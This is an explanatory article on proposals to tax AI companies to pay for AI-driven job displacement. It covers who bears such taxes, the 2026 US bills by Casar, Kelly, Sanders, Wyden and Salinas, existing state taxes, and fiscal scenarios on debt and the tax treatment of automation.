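# Taxing AI companies to pay for AI-driven disruption: the arguments and who would bear the cost

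## What is a tax on AI companies, and who can end up paying it?

A tax on AI companies is a payment that the law requires companies to make to government for building, running or selling artificial intelligence. Some proposals would charge a fraction of a cent for each small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Others would take a percentage of sales or profits, take a block of company shares, or charge a fee on the electricity that data centres use. Many sponsors of these proposals want to spend the money on people who lose work or pay because AI does tasks that people used to do. The idea grew out of an older academic debate over "robot taxes". *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces its move over a few years into legislatures and AI companies' own policy papers.

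A firm that pays a tax can pass part of the cost on to other people by raising its prices, paying its staff less or buying less from its suppliers. To trace that cost, it helps to know which firms stand between a computer chip and the person who uses an AI's answer.

### One request, and the firms behind it

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers charge most business customers by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Compute is the computing power that AI runs on, mainly specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it for training, when they build a model from very large amounts of data, and for inference, when the finished model answers a request. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on the tokens customers buy covers inference but not training, whereas a tax on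 data-centre computing covers both.

Suppose a lawyer uses an AI product to check a tenant's lease. The legal software firm that sells the product probably did not build the underlying model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that take OpenAI's models, train them further on their own legal data and sell the result. The software firm may buy access to the model from its developer or from a cloud company that resells it. Anthropic, for example, sells one of the leading models both directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Either way, the model runs on chips in a data centre, whose operator pays for the chips, electricity and cooling water. The law firm pays the software firm, and the tenant pays the law firm. The tenant is the final consumer and may not know that AI was used.

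A legislature could charge a tax at any of these links.

| Link | What it sells | Where a tax could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Processors | Each chip sold, or the maker's profit |
| Data-centre operator | Computing time | Electricity, water, hours of computing, or the value of buildings and equipment |
| Model developer | Tokens and subscriptions | Tokens, revenue, profit or the company's shares |
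| Cloud seller | Access to developers' models | AI sales, with the tax added at the checkout |
| Business customer | Its own goods or services | Its spending on AI, or its profit |
| Final consumer | Nothing further | The purchase, through a sales tax or value-added tax |

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart links among about 9,700 organisations, stresses that one organisation often fills several roles. For example, a cloud provider may also train models and distribute applications. This complicates any tax on sales between stages of the supply chain, because a company that does all three jobs in-house makes no sale between them.

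Competition also varies along the chain. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, uses 2024 figures that put Nvidia's share of the market for specialised AI chips above 90% and the three largest cloud companies' combined share of the cloud market at nearly three-quarters. Models and applications looked more open to rivals, though a handful of developers still dominated.

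### What the tax counts

Every tax needs a base, the thing that officials measure and charge for. AI proposals use four kinds: units, revenue, profit and assets.

Units are physical or digital quantities, such as tokens, hours of computing or kilowatt-hours of electricity. Utilities already meter electricity, but tokens are more contentious. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that anyone can identify a single token reliably enough to tax it. This seems too strong, since developers count tokens every day to bill customers. It is harder to compare counts between developers, because they split text in different ways and the same document can yield different counts on two models.

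Revenue is what a firm takes in, and profit is what remains after costs. This distinction is central to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Services Taxes (DSTs)* (2019), an analysis for the US Congress of European taxes on large digital firms, because a revenue tax is owed regardless of the firm's costs. If a developer sells $100 of AI services that cost it $90 to provide, a 3% tax on revenue takes $3, nearly a third of its $10 profit, while a 3% tax on profit takes 30 cents. If the same services cost $110 to provide, the developer still owes $3 under the revenue tax but nothing under the profit tax.

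Assets are things that a firm or its owners hold, such as chips, buildings, or shares of the company itself. An equity levy is a tax on assets because the company pays it by handing shares to the government.

The legislature must also choose between a specific tax, which is a fixed sum per unit, and an ad valorem tax, which is a percentage of the price. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. If the lease runs to 20,000 tokens and the answer to 2,000, the software firm pays 24 cents. A specific tax of $1 per million tokens would add 2.2 cents to that bill, and a 10% ad valorem tax would add 2.4 cents. The effects differ more when prices change. The previous version of the model cost $10 and $50, which made the same request 30 cents. After the price cut, the specific tax still collects 2.2 cents, but that is about 9% of the price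 instead of 7%. The ad valorem tax falls from 3 cents to 2.4. A specific tax also takes a larger share of the price of cheaper models. For one that sells at $1 per million tokens, the same tax would equal the entire price.

A tax on revenue can also tax the same spending more than once when businesses sell to each other. The Business Engineer's newsletter report *The Shape of The AI Economy* cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View of how $100 of customer spending on AI is divided. The application firm keeps $40, the model developer $30 and the company that hosts the computing $30. But the application firm takes in the full $100 before it pays the developer $60, and the developer pays $30 of that to the host, so their receipts add up to $190. A 10% tax on every firm's revenue would therefore collect $19 on $100 of final spending. This build-up, called cascading, gets worse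 if each firm raises its price to cover the tax, because the next firm then pays tax on the tax. One company that did all three jobs would owe only $10. A 10% value-added tax avoids the problem by letting each business subtract the tax on its purchases, so the three firms would owe $4, $3 and $3.

This is why Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would apply token taxes to consumer chatbots and exempt AI that businesses use in production. (Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic.) Some politicians have proposed the reverse. The campaign of Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California in 2026, told Bloomberg Government that his token tax would fall on large-scale corporate use and spare consumers.

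### Who owes the tax and who loses by it

A fuel tax shows the difference between paying a tax and bearing it. Suppose a government charges fuel distributors 20 cents a gallon. The distributors legally owe the money, so the statutory incidence falls on them. If the pump price then rises by 15 cents, drivers bear three-quarters of the tax, even though they don't legally owe it. The other 5 cents reduces the incomes of people on the selling side, perhaps station owners, refinery shareholders or staff. This final division of the loss is the economic incidence. The share that reaches the buyer's price, here 75%, is the pass-through.

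The 15 cents depends mostly on how easily buyers and sellers can do something else. Elasticity measures this as the percentage change in the quantity that people buy or supply when the price changes by 1%. A commuter with a long drive and no bus will buy nearly as much fuel as before, which is inelastic demand, so sellers can pass on most of the tax. Drivers who live near untaxed pumps across a border can buy there instead, so sellers who raise prices lose them. Sellers' alternatives matter too. Sellers who can readily move their money into another business will not accept a lower return for long, but the owner of a refinery, which can't be moved, may have to.

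A customer's alternatives to paying more for AI depend on which developers the legislature taxes. If it taxes only one, a law firm can avoid the tax by switching to a rival. If it taxes all of them, the firm has fewer options. It can use less AI, run a freely downloadable model on its own machines, or give the work to a paralegal.

Who bears the tax also depends on how much sellers compete. In the Congressional Research Service's simplest case, competition among many firms leaves each with only the normal return on its investment. None can absorb a tax indefinitely, so some leave the market, prices rise, and in the long run buyers bear the whole tax. If those buyers are businesses in equally competitive markets, they raise their own prices in turn, and the final consumer ends up paying the tax. Sellers with market power bear at least part of it through lower profits.

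The profit that companies can lose without leaving is economic rent, which Korinek and Lockwood define as a return above what is necessary to induce an activity. Their examples include land, rights to radio spectrum, data sets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits. A tax on rent alone is hard to pass on to customers, because the firm already charges the price that earns it the most, and taxing part of the surplus does not make a different price more profitable. But a token tax raises the cost of each sale, which gives the firm a reason to charge more.

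It is much less clear how much rent there is in AI and who collects it. *AI Value Capture*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, rose from 38% to over 70% in the early months of 2026. AI companies may have less room to absorb a tax than that margin suggests, because it leaves out the cost of research and of training the next model, and investors who backed several of these companies need the winners to pay for the losers. Nvidia also had gross margins above 70%, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, so a large share of the rent may go to a supplier that a tax on model developers would not directly affect.

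### The people at the end of the chain

Companies are legal structures, and any money they pay in tax comes ultimately from people. Six groups could lose from an AI tax.

Shareholders lose if profits fall. They include founders, venture funds and pension savers, but share ownership is very unequal. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the richest tenth of US households held 84% of household-owned stock by value in 2016. AI companies' staff lose if their employers hire fewer people or offer lower pay, and many of them also own shares. Suppliers lose if AI developers buy fewer chips, rent less computing or negotiate lower prices. A dominant chip maker has large enough profits to accept lower prices, but its customers have little power to negotiate them because it is dominant.

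If developers raise prices because of the tax, their business customers bear whatever part of the increase they cannot pass on to their own customers. Consumers bear the rest, including people who have never used a chatbot but buy insurance, software or legal advice from firms that use AI. A tax that reaches consumers may well be regressive, meaning it takes a larger share of income from poorer households. Excise taxes, which apply to particular goods such as fuel, alcohol and tobacco, often work that way. In 2013, federal excise taxes took an average of 1.7% of income from the poorest fifth of US households and 0.4% from the richest fifth, according to Congressional Budget Office figures quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

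The effect on workers at businesses that buy AI is the hardest to predict. If AI would otherwise replace them, a higher price for AI protects their jobs, at least for a time. If they use AI as a tool, the tax raises the cost of equipping them, and their employer may respond by holding down pay. Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, contends that taxing AI to help workers would hurt them instead. Whether Michel is right depends on how often AI replaces workers and how often it assists them, which could vary even within the same office.

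### What the tax is for

Governments tax for three broad reasons: to raise money, to discourage an activity, and to redistribute income or wealth. Proposals to tax AI usually combine them. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) interprets the proposals as mainly meant to tax a sector that may become a large share of the economy, but notes that some advocates also want to slow the sector down so that society has time to adjust. ITEP (2026), a tax policy research group in Washington, sorts the options for Congress into stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations, charges for specific effects of AI, such as job displacement and energy demand, and a direct public stake in AI companies.

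The case for taxing AI companies to raise money is based on how heavily governments rely on taxing wages. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026, Bloomberg Government reports, so a shift of income from workers to companies could leave the government short of revenue even if the economy grew. A tax meant to raise money works best on a base that doesn't shrink or move away when taxed. A tax meant to discourage an activity succeeds when people do less of it, which also reduces the revenue.

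The aims also differ in who should bear the tax. If developers pass on a token tax in full, businesses pay more for AI and use less of it, which serves the aim of slowing automation. Faivre and Cen observe that taxes meant to discourage an activity often work by raising prices. But if the aim is to make AI companies' shareholders compensate displaced workers, the tax fails, because customers pay it instead. If a tax fell entirely on rent, shareholders would pay it, but employers would have no new reason to keep workers. Redistribution also depends on how the revenue is spent. Unless the law reserves it for displaced workers, it can go into the general budget and pay for something else.

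## Which AI taxes have been proposed or enacted?

Congress has not enacted a tax aimed specifically at AI companies, but its members drafted at least five between June and October 2026. Four of the sponsors are Democrats, and the fifth, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, is an independent who caucuses with them. Other politicians and several technology company leaders have suggested taxes without writing a bill.

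*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for a policy group at Vanderbilt University, lists options for local, state and federal governments, from a fee on the water data centres use to a surcharge on employers for the workers they displace. The proposals that have sponsors would mostly tax tokens, revenue, profits, shares or data centres.

| Proposal | Date (2026) | Base | Rate | Payer | Use of the money | Status |
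|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | August | Value of tokens, or AI revenue | 2% of tokens or 3% of revenue, whichever is more; higher if unemployment rises | Firms that develop, modify or sell access to large models | Grants to create jobs | In House committees |
| AI Horizon Fund (Kelly) | September | Digital advertising revenue, AI usage, excess profits | None reported | Largest technology companies | Worker programmes, unemployment benefits | Introduced in the Senate |
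| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | June | Company shares | Half of all equity | Companies with over $200 million of AI receipts | Payments to the public, public services | In Senate Finance Committee |
| Data-centre tax package (Wyden) | August and October | Gross receipts, in the August version | None announced | Data-centre operators | Help for displaced workers | Discussion draft |
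| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Salinas) | August | Electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres above 1 megawatt | Housing, public lands, waste clean-up, infrastructure | Introduced in the House |
| Warren's plan | May | Data centres' energy use | None reported | Data centres | Health care, jobs, education | Magazine article |
| McMorrow's plan | By June | Tokens in commercial use | None reported | Not specified | Apprenticeships | Policy plan |
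| Amodei's suggestion | By September | Revenue from model use | 3% | AI companies | Redistribution | Public remark |

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The most detailed plan for a token tax is H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 6 August 2026 with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. According to Congress's page for the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the House sent the bill to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the tax-writing Committee on Ways and Means.

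The tax would apply to firms that develop large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and to firms that modify those models or sell access to them. *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, adds that some research and non-profit uses would be exempt. A cloud company that resells a developer's model could therefore owe the tax as well as the developer, and a legal software firm that trains the model further on its own data could owe it too, if it is large enough to be covered. The summary mentions no deduction for tax that an earlier seller has already paid, so the tax could build up with each sale.

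Each year a covered company would pay the larger of two amounts. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models processed. The second is 3% of what customers paid it for AI services, plus 3% of the value of certain dealings with related companies.

Suppose a company's models process tokens worth $20 billion in a year, and its AI revenue is $10 billion. The token calculation gives $400 million and the revenue calculation gives $300 million, so the company owes $400 million, or 4% of its AI revenue. If the tokens were worth only $12 billion, the token calculation would give $240 million and the company would owe $300 million instead. The token calculation produces the larger bill whenever the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the company's AI revenue.

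A gap that wide could arise if the company gave many users free access, sold at a steep discount or used its models heavily for its own work. A tax on sales alone would miss that use. Whether the token calculation would capture it depends on which tokens count. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, describes the base as the value of the tokens that companies sell, whereas PRIA describes it as the value of the tokens they process. If only sold tokens counted, the token calculation would rarely be the larger one, since a company's revenue normally includes what it charges for tokens. The bill's official title refers to a tax on "token usage", which fits the broader reading better.

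The 2% and 3% rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or lower, as measured by the Labor Department's U-4 rate, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count. Above 5%, both rates would rise by formula, so that the jobs programme could grow when more people needed it. They would rise whatever the cause of the unemployment, so a banking crisis that put people out of work would raise the tax on AI just as AI layoffs would. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

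Open-weight models need a separate rule because anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. Casar's office says the company deploying such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A large law firm that downloaded a model and dismissed its paralegals would presumably owe the tax, while one that gave the same model to its paralegals might not. Tax officials could find these cases hard to tell apart, especially if a firm dismissed nobody but stopped hiring.

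All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration inside the Labor Department. States, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits would compete for grants to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be for at least 30 hours a week, with health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person would have to do the main duties. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for training. PRIA's summary does not restrict the jobs to people who lost work because of AI. This avoids having to prove why someone was laid off, but some of the money would help people who lost work for other reasons or did not lose work at all.

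Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) classifies the measure as an indirect tax, like sales taxes and fuel duties. Casar presents the bill as a way to make AI companies pay, but customers usually bear taxes of this kind.

### What business leaders and state politicians have suggested

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that the federal government could take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, *Fortune*, 2026). He said that this was not in his economic interest but called it a "reasonable solution to the problem." Casar's bill would start at the same rate on revenue. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Amodei argued more generally for heavier taxation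 if AI produces extreme inequality. He also warned billionaires that if they refused to support a good version of such a tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob."

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said that his firm was willing to pay a 10% tax on its token usage. This amounts to an offer to bear the tax as a buyer of AI. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has called for taxes on both tokens and robots, arguing that the current tax system encourages employers to replace people with machines.

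The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a fixed tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. At 50 cents, it would add about 6% to the price of Claude Fable 5.2's input tokens and just over 1% to the price of its output tokens. Because the amount is fixed, the tax would raise the price of cheaper models by a larger percentage, unlike Amodei's and Weinberg's percentage taxes.

No company committed to a particular bill in these remarks. Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes or public-ownership plans then before Congress, and neither responded.

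Some state politicians have also called for token taxes. Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, proposed funding apprenticeships with a token tax on commercial uses of AI, according to Roll Call. Like Tom Steyer's proposal in California, hers would exempt private users of chatbots.

### Kelly's three taxes

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would place three new taxes on the largest technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The taxes would apply to digital advertising revenue, AI usage (measured by the data that models generate), and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The usage tax seems close to a token tax that covers models' output but not their input.

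These taxes could reach different companies. An advertising tax raises money from firms such as Google and Meta whether or not their AI products make a profit. An excess-profits tax would for now raise nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were all unprofitable when Ramzanali wrote in October 2026. Its revenue would therefore depend on whether "AI firms" includes profitable suppliers such as Nvidia, and on what level of profit the law treats as normal.

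The revenue would go into an AI Horizon Fund. Congress would start it with $30 billion of public money so that the fund could begin spending before much tax came in, and the fund would repay that sum to the Treasury over time. It would support small businesses and paid routes into work that relies on human judgement, trust or physical presence. It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. Kelly had no co-sponsors when the bill appeared.

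### Sanders's share transfer

Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take shares instead of cash. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) records that Sanders introduced it on 18 June 2026 and that the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee. It also had no co-sponsors by late September.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, large AI models or advanced robotics. This seems to include chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers. Press descriptions make the bill sound narrower. Osmonbekov, for example, calls it a one-time tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. For models, the threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training, which the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improved.

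A covered company would issue new shares to the government until the Treasury held half of its shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but their stake in the company would fall from 100% to 50%. The company would pay no cash, and its costs of serving customers would not change.

After the first transfer, the company would owe the government a matching number of new shares whenever it issued more, including shares it gives staff as pay. If it granted employees 1 million shares, it would also owe the Treasury 1 million. This would stop the company from shrinking the public stake by issuing stock, but it would also make paying staff or raising money with shares more expensive for the existing owners. If the bill required a company to split off its AI business, the tax would apply only to that business.

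A seven-member commission would manage the shares, vote them and choose as many directors as the stake allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of the company's financial interests without legal liability. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less administrative costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care and education. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares to make these payments, but if the companies paid no dividends, it would probably have to sell some.

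Sanders's bill cites industry support for the general idea of a public fund, quoting OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and Anthropic's for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). According to Osmonbekov, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. That is far less than agreeing to hand over half the company and its votes, as the bill would require.

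### Taxes on data centres

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, published a paper on data-centre taxation on 6 August 2026. The paper called for a tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. It made direct aid for people hurt by AI's economic effects a priority for the revenue.

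Wyden followed it with draft legislation on 23 October. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes an excise tax on data-centre operators but gives no rate. The definition of receipts could matter as much as the rate, because a company that rents out computing has receipts from its tenants, while one that runs its own models on its own machines may sell no computing.

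The same draft would remove tax breaks for data centres, including bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. Without it, companies would still deduct the full cost, but over several years. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had introduced a separate bill in July to end bonus depreciation for data centres.

Wyden put the help for workers in a companion bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. It would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, extend benefits during downturns and create an allowance for jobseekers the current system excludes, such as gig workers. A new Transition Wages programme would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Senators Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren co-sponsor this bill, but the Senate Finance Committee's announcement does not list them as sponsors of the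 tax.

Representative Andrea Salinas, also of Oregon, proposed taxing the electricity that data centres use. The Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. A 100-megawatt centre running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. The revenue would go to public lands, affordable housing, hazardous-waste sites and infrastructure, so the tax would compensate communities more than displaced workers.

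Warren proposed another tax on data centres' energy use in a *Time* article in May, alongside a wealth tax and changes to the corporate minimum tax. Roll Call quotes Warren's aims for the revenue, which include health care as a human right and a guaranteed good job for every American. These aims would cost far more than a programme for people who lose work to AI.

### What is already law

AI companies are already subject to ordinary taxes on profits, property and purchases, but many pay little, partly because lawmakers have given them exemptions. Unprofitable developers owe no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali cites an estimate that five profitable companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and some local governments reduce data centres' property taxes.

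State and city taxes that apply to AI mostly do so because they cover computing in general. Maryland's 2025 budget law put a 3% sales tax on data and information technology services, including those that businesses buy from each other. Chicago charges its personal property lease transaction tax, 11% in 2025, on software that customers use remotely on a provider's computers. On its face, that would include many paid AI services. Virginia taxes the electricity that data centres use.

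Outside the United States, politicians have discussed AI taxes more than they have drafted them. Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that members of Parliament had joined companies and US lawmakers in suggesting levies to offset job displacement, but that the proposals were extremely vague about what they would tax. In an earlier debate over robots, the European Parliament called for common rules on robotics in 2017 but rejected a robot tax to support displaced workers. South Korea moved that year to cut a tax deduction for companies that invest in automation, a more modest step that made automation less attractive without creating a new tax.

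### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. The plans that lawmakers, aides and advocates described to Reuters three days after the vote do not include taxes on AI. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, lists bills to protect consumers from rising electricity costs, require independent testing of advanced models and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Schumer, whom colleagues expect to become Senate majority leader, named energy costs as a priority.

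The tax bills in committee will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. They should find it easier to get a hearing, because their party will run the committees. Getting a law past President Trump will be much harder, because he has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass each year.

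Republicans are somewhat divided over taxing AI companies. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call that a tax would slow AI development or push it abroad. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the effort to tax the companies "not bad," but he has not sponsored any of the five tax measures. The bills on AI and jobs with sponsors from both parties would track layoffs or subsidise retraining. One would give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year.

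Ramzanali cites two polls in which majorities favoured new taxes. In an October 2026 survey for Project 270, 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey for Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers. Support for that tax might be lower if respondents were told that prices could rise, as well as that large corporations would pay and workers would benefit.

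## Why should AI companies pay for the disruption AI causes?

The simplest argument is that AI companies sell the product that puts people out of work. Representative Sara Jacobs, a co-sponsor of Casar's bill, gave roughly this reason in a statement that Leddy quotes. She said the bill would tax some uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts," and create jobs for workers left behind.

Governments don't usually make inventors compensate the people their inventions replace, as when word processors replaced typists. The case for treating AI differently depends partly on how badly displaced workers fare. Dynan and colleagues review research showing that people who lose their jobs often earn less for years afterwards, and one study attributes nearly half of that loss to technological change. Ten years after mechanical switches replaced US telephone operators, the former operators tended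 to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

This is a good reason for someone to help displaced workers, but a weaker reason to make AI developers pay. An employer who replaces a paralegal with AI saves the salary, and the employer's clients may get cheaper advice, so the developer receives only part of the gain.

### Has AI displaced workers yet?

There is little sign so far of job losses large enough to shrink the country's total wages. In January 2026 Korinek and Lockwood thought AI might explain some disappointing jobs data, but said this was not yet clear. Tax receipts suggest that wages have kept growing since. In the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), payroll taxes for October to April total $1,071 billion, 5% more than a year earlier. Income and payroll taxes were still raising federal receipts at the end of June, according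 to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

National totals would barely move, though, if call centres dismissed tens of thousands of people, or if law firms stopped hiring juniors, while pay rose elsewhere. They also cannot show what wages would have been without AI. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that millions of workers, many of them in clerical and administrative roles, are in jobs exposed to AI and would struggle to move to new ones. The estimate does not measure how many people have already lost work.

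In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 article for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel consider widespread job loss less certain than the danger from federal debt. Douglas Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that he doubts AI will displace workers too quickly for the country to cope. On this evidence, an AI tax enacted now would mostly prepare for future displacement and compensate much less for past damage.

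### A government that lives on wages

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Payroll taxes supply about 36% of revenue and the individual income tax about 49%. They count four-fifths of the income tax as tax on labour, since roughly a fifth falls on business and investment income. The same method gives just under 75% for the first seven months of fiscal 2026. It somewhat overstates the dependence on wages because it includes tax on retirement income, which people would still receive if AI took over their former jobs.

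The government taxes capital more lightly than work, so if AI shifted income from workers to shareholders, the government would lose revenue just as more people needed unemployment benefits and retraining. But AI should also make the economy bigger, and a lower average tax rate on a much larger total income could still bring in more money.

Dynan and colleagues explore this trade-off in four scenarios. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades. They then add faster growth in total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. They do not say how likely each scenario is.

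| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 49% lower |
| Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth, from work and capital | About 49% lower |
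| Permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49% lower |

Debt still rises from today's level in every scenario. In the first scenario, higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 points of improvement. Another 30 arise because federal spending, excluding interest, grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, so they fall behind when higher productivity raises wages. The remaining 7 points come from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has generally kept revenue and many kinds of spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

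The second scenario reduces debt further because richer households pay a higher average federal tax rate, 25.9% compared with 20.6% for all households. Gordon and Patel write that debt falls most when income shifts from labour to capital, but the fourth scenario reduces debt only as much as the second and third, despite adding twice as much productivity growth.

The tax rate on capital explains the tie. Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of about 10% on new investments that earn just enough to cover their financing costs, and 28% on existing assets and above-normal profits. Weighting the two rates equally gives 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for tax evasion. If the extra income in the fourth scenario went to both labour and capital and the government taxed it at 25.9%, debt would be 94 percentage points of GDP lower than projected, instead of 49. It would end at about 81% of GDP, below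 today's level.

A large shift of income from labor to capital could cost the government nearly half the fiscal benefit of faster growth. This supports the worry about the tax base, but the problem is how the country taxes capital in general. If an insurer made more money by using AI, a tax on tokens would not change the tax rate on the insurer's profits.

These scenarios also leave out some of the cost of unemployment. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, cites an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale that AI could reduce annual deficits by 1.6% of GDP if productivity grew strongly, but by only 0.8% once the model included possible effects on the labour market.

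### A tax code that favours machines

Even if AI companies owe nothing extra for job losses, the US tax system may encourage too many job losses by taxing labour more heavily than the equipment and software that can replace it. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated an effective tax rate on labour of 25.5%, based on a 15.3% payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10%, adjusted for fringe benefits. The rate rises to 33.5% if it includes the public benefits that people lose when they work. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law.

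The labour rate is a share of everything an employer spends on a worker, while the capital rate is a share of a machine's net return, after allowing for wear. If a $100,000 machine earns a net return of 5%, or $5,000 a year, a 10% effective rate means $500 in tax a year.

Congress has since made the tax treatment of machines more generous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the 2025 tax law reduced the rate on corporate equipment from 10.8% to 3.3% and the rate on ready-made software from 20.2% to 1.8%. The rate on research and development went from −28.5% to −47.2%, where a negative rate means the tax system subsidises the investment. The rate on commercial buildings stayed at about 22%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Acemoglu and colleagues used the taxes companies actually paid, while the Congressional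 Research Service starts from the rates written in law.

The low rates come largely from bonus depreciation, also called "expensing". A company that buys a server for $100 can deduct the full price immediately, which cuts its tax bill by $21 at the 21% corporate rate. In effect, the government pays 21% of the cost and later takes 21% of the income. For an investment that only just breaks even, the two cancel out. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) attributes the remaining 1.8% rate on software to individual taxes and interest deductions. If the server earns far more than it cost, the company still pays 21% on the extra profit, so expensing encourages companies to buy machines but doesn't exempt economic rent from tax.

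Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and that moving to them from the system of the 2010s would raise employment by 4%. These numbers depend heavily on how much investment would fall if taxes rose. The economist Eric Zwick, commenting on the paper, notes that it uses a capital supply elasticity of 0.65, while another study estimated 6 to 14. If the higher estimates are right, a tax on capital would do much more damage. Zwick also cites studies in which faster tax depreciation raised companies' total pay and left employment unchanged or higher. In one of them, companies added skilled workers but cut unskilled ones.

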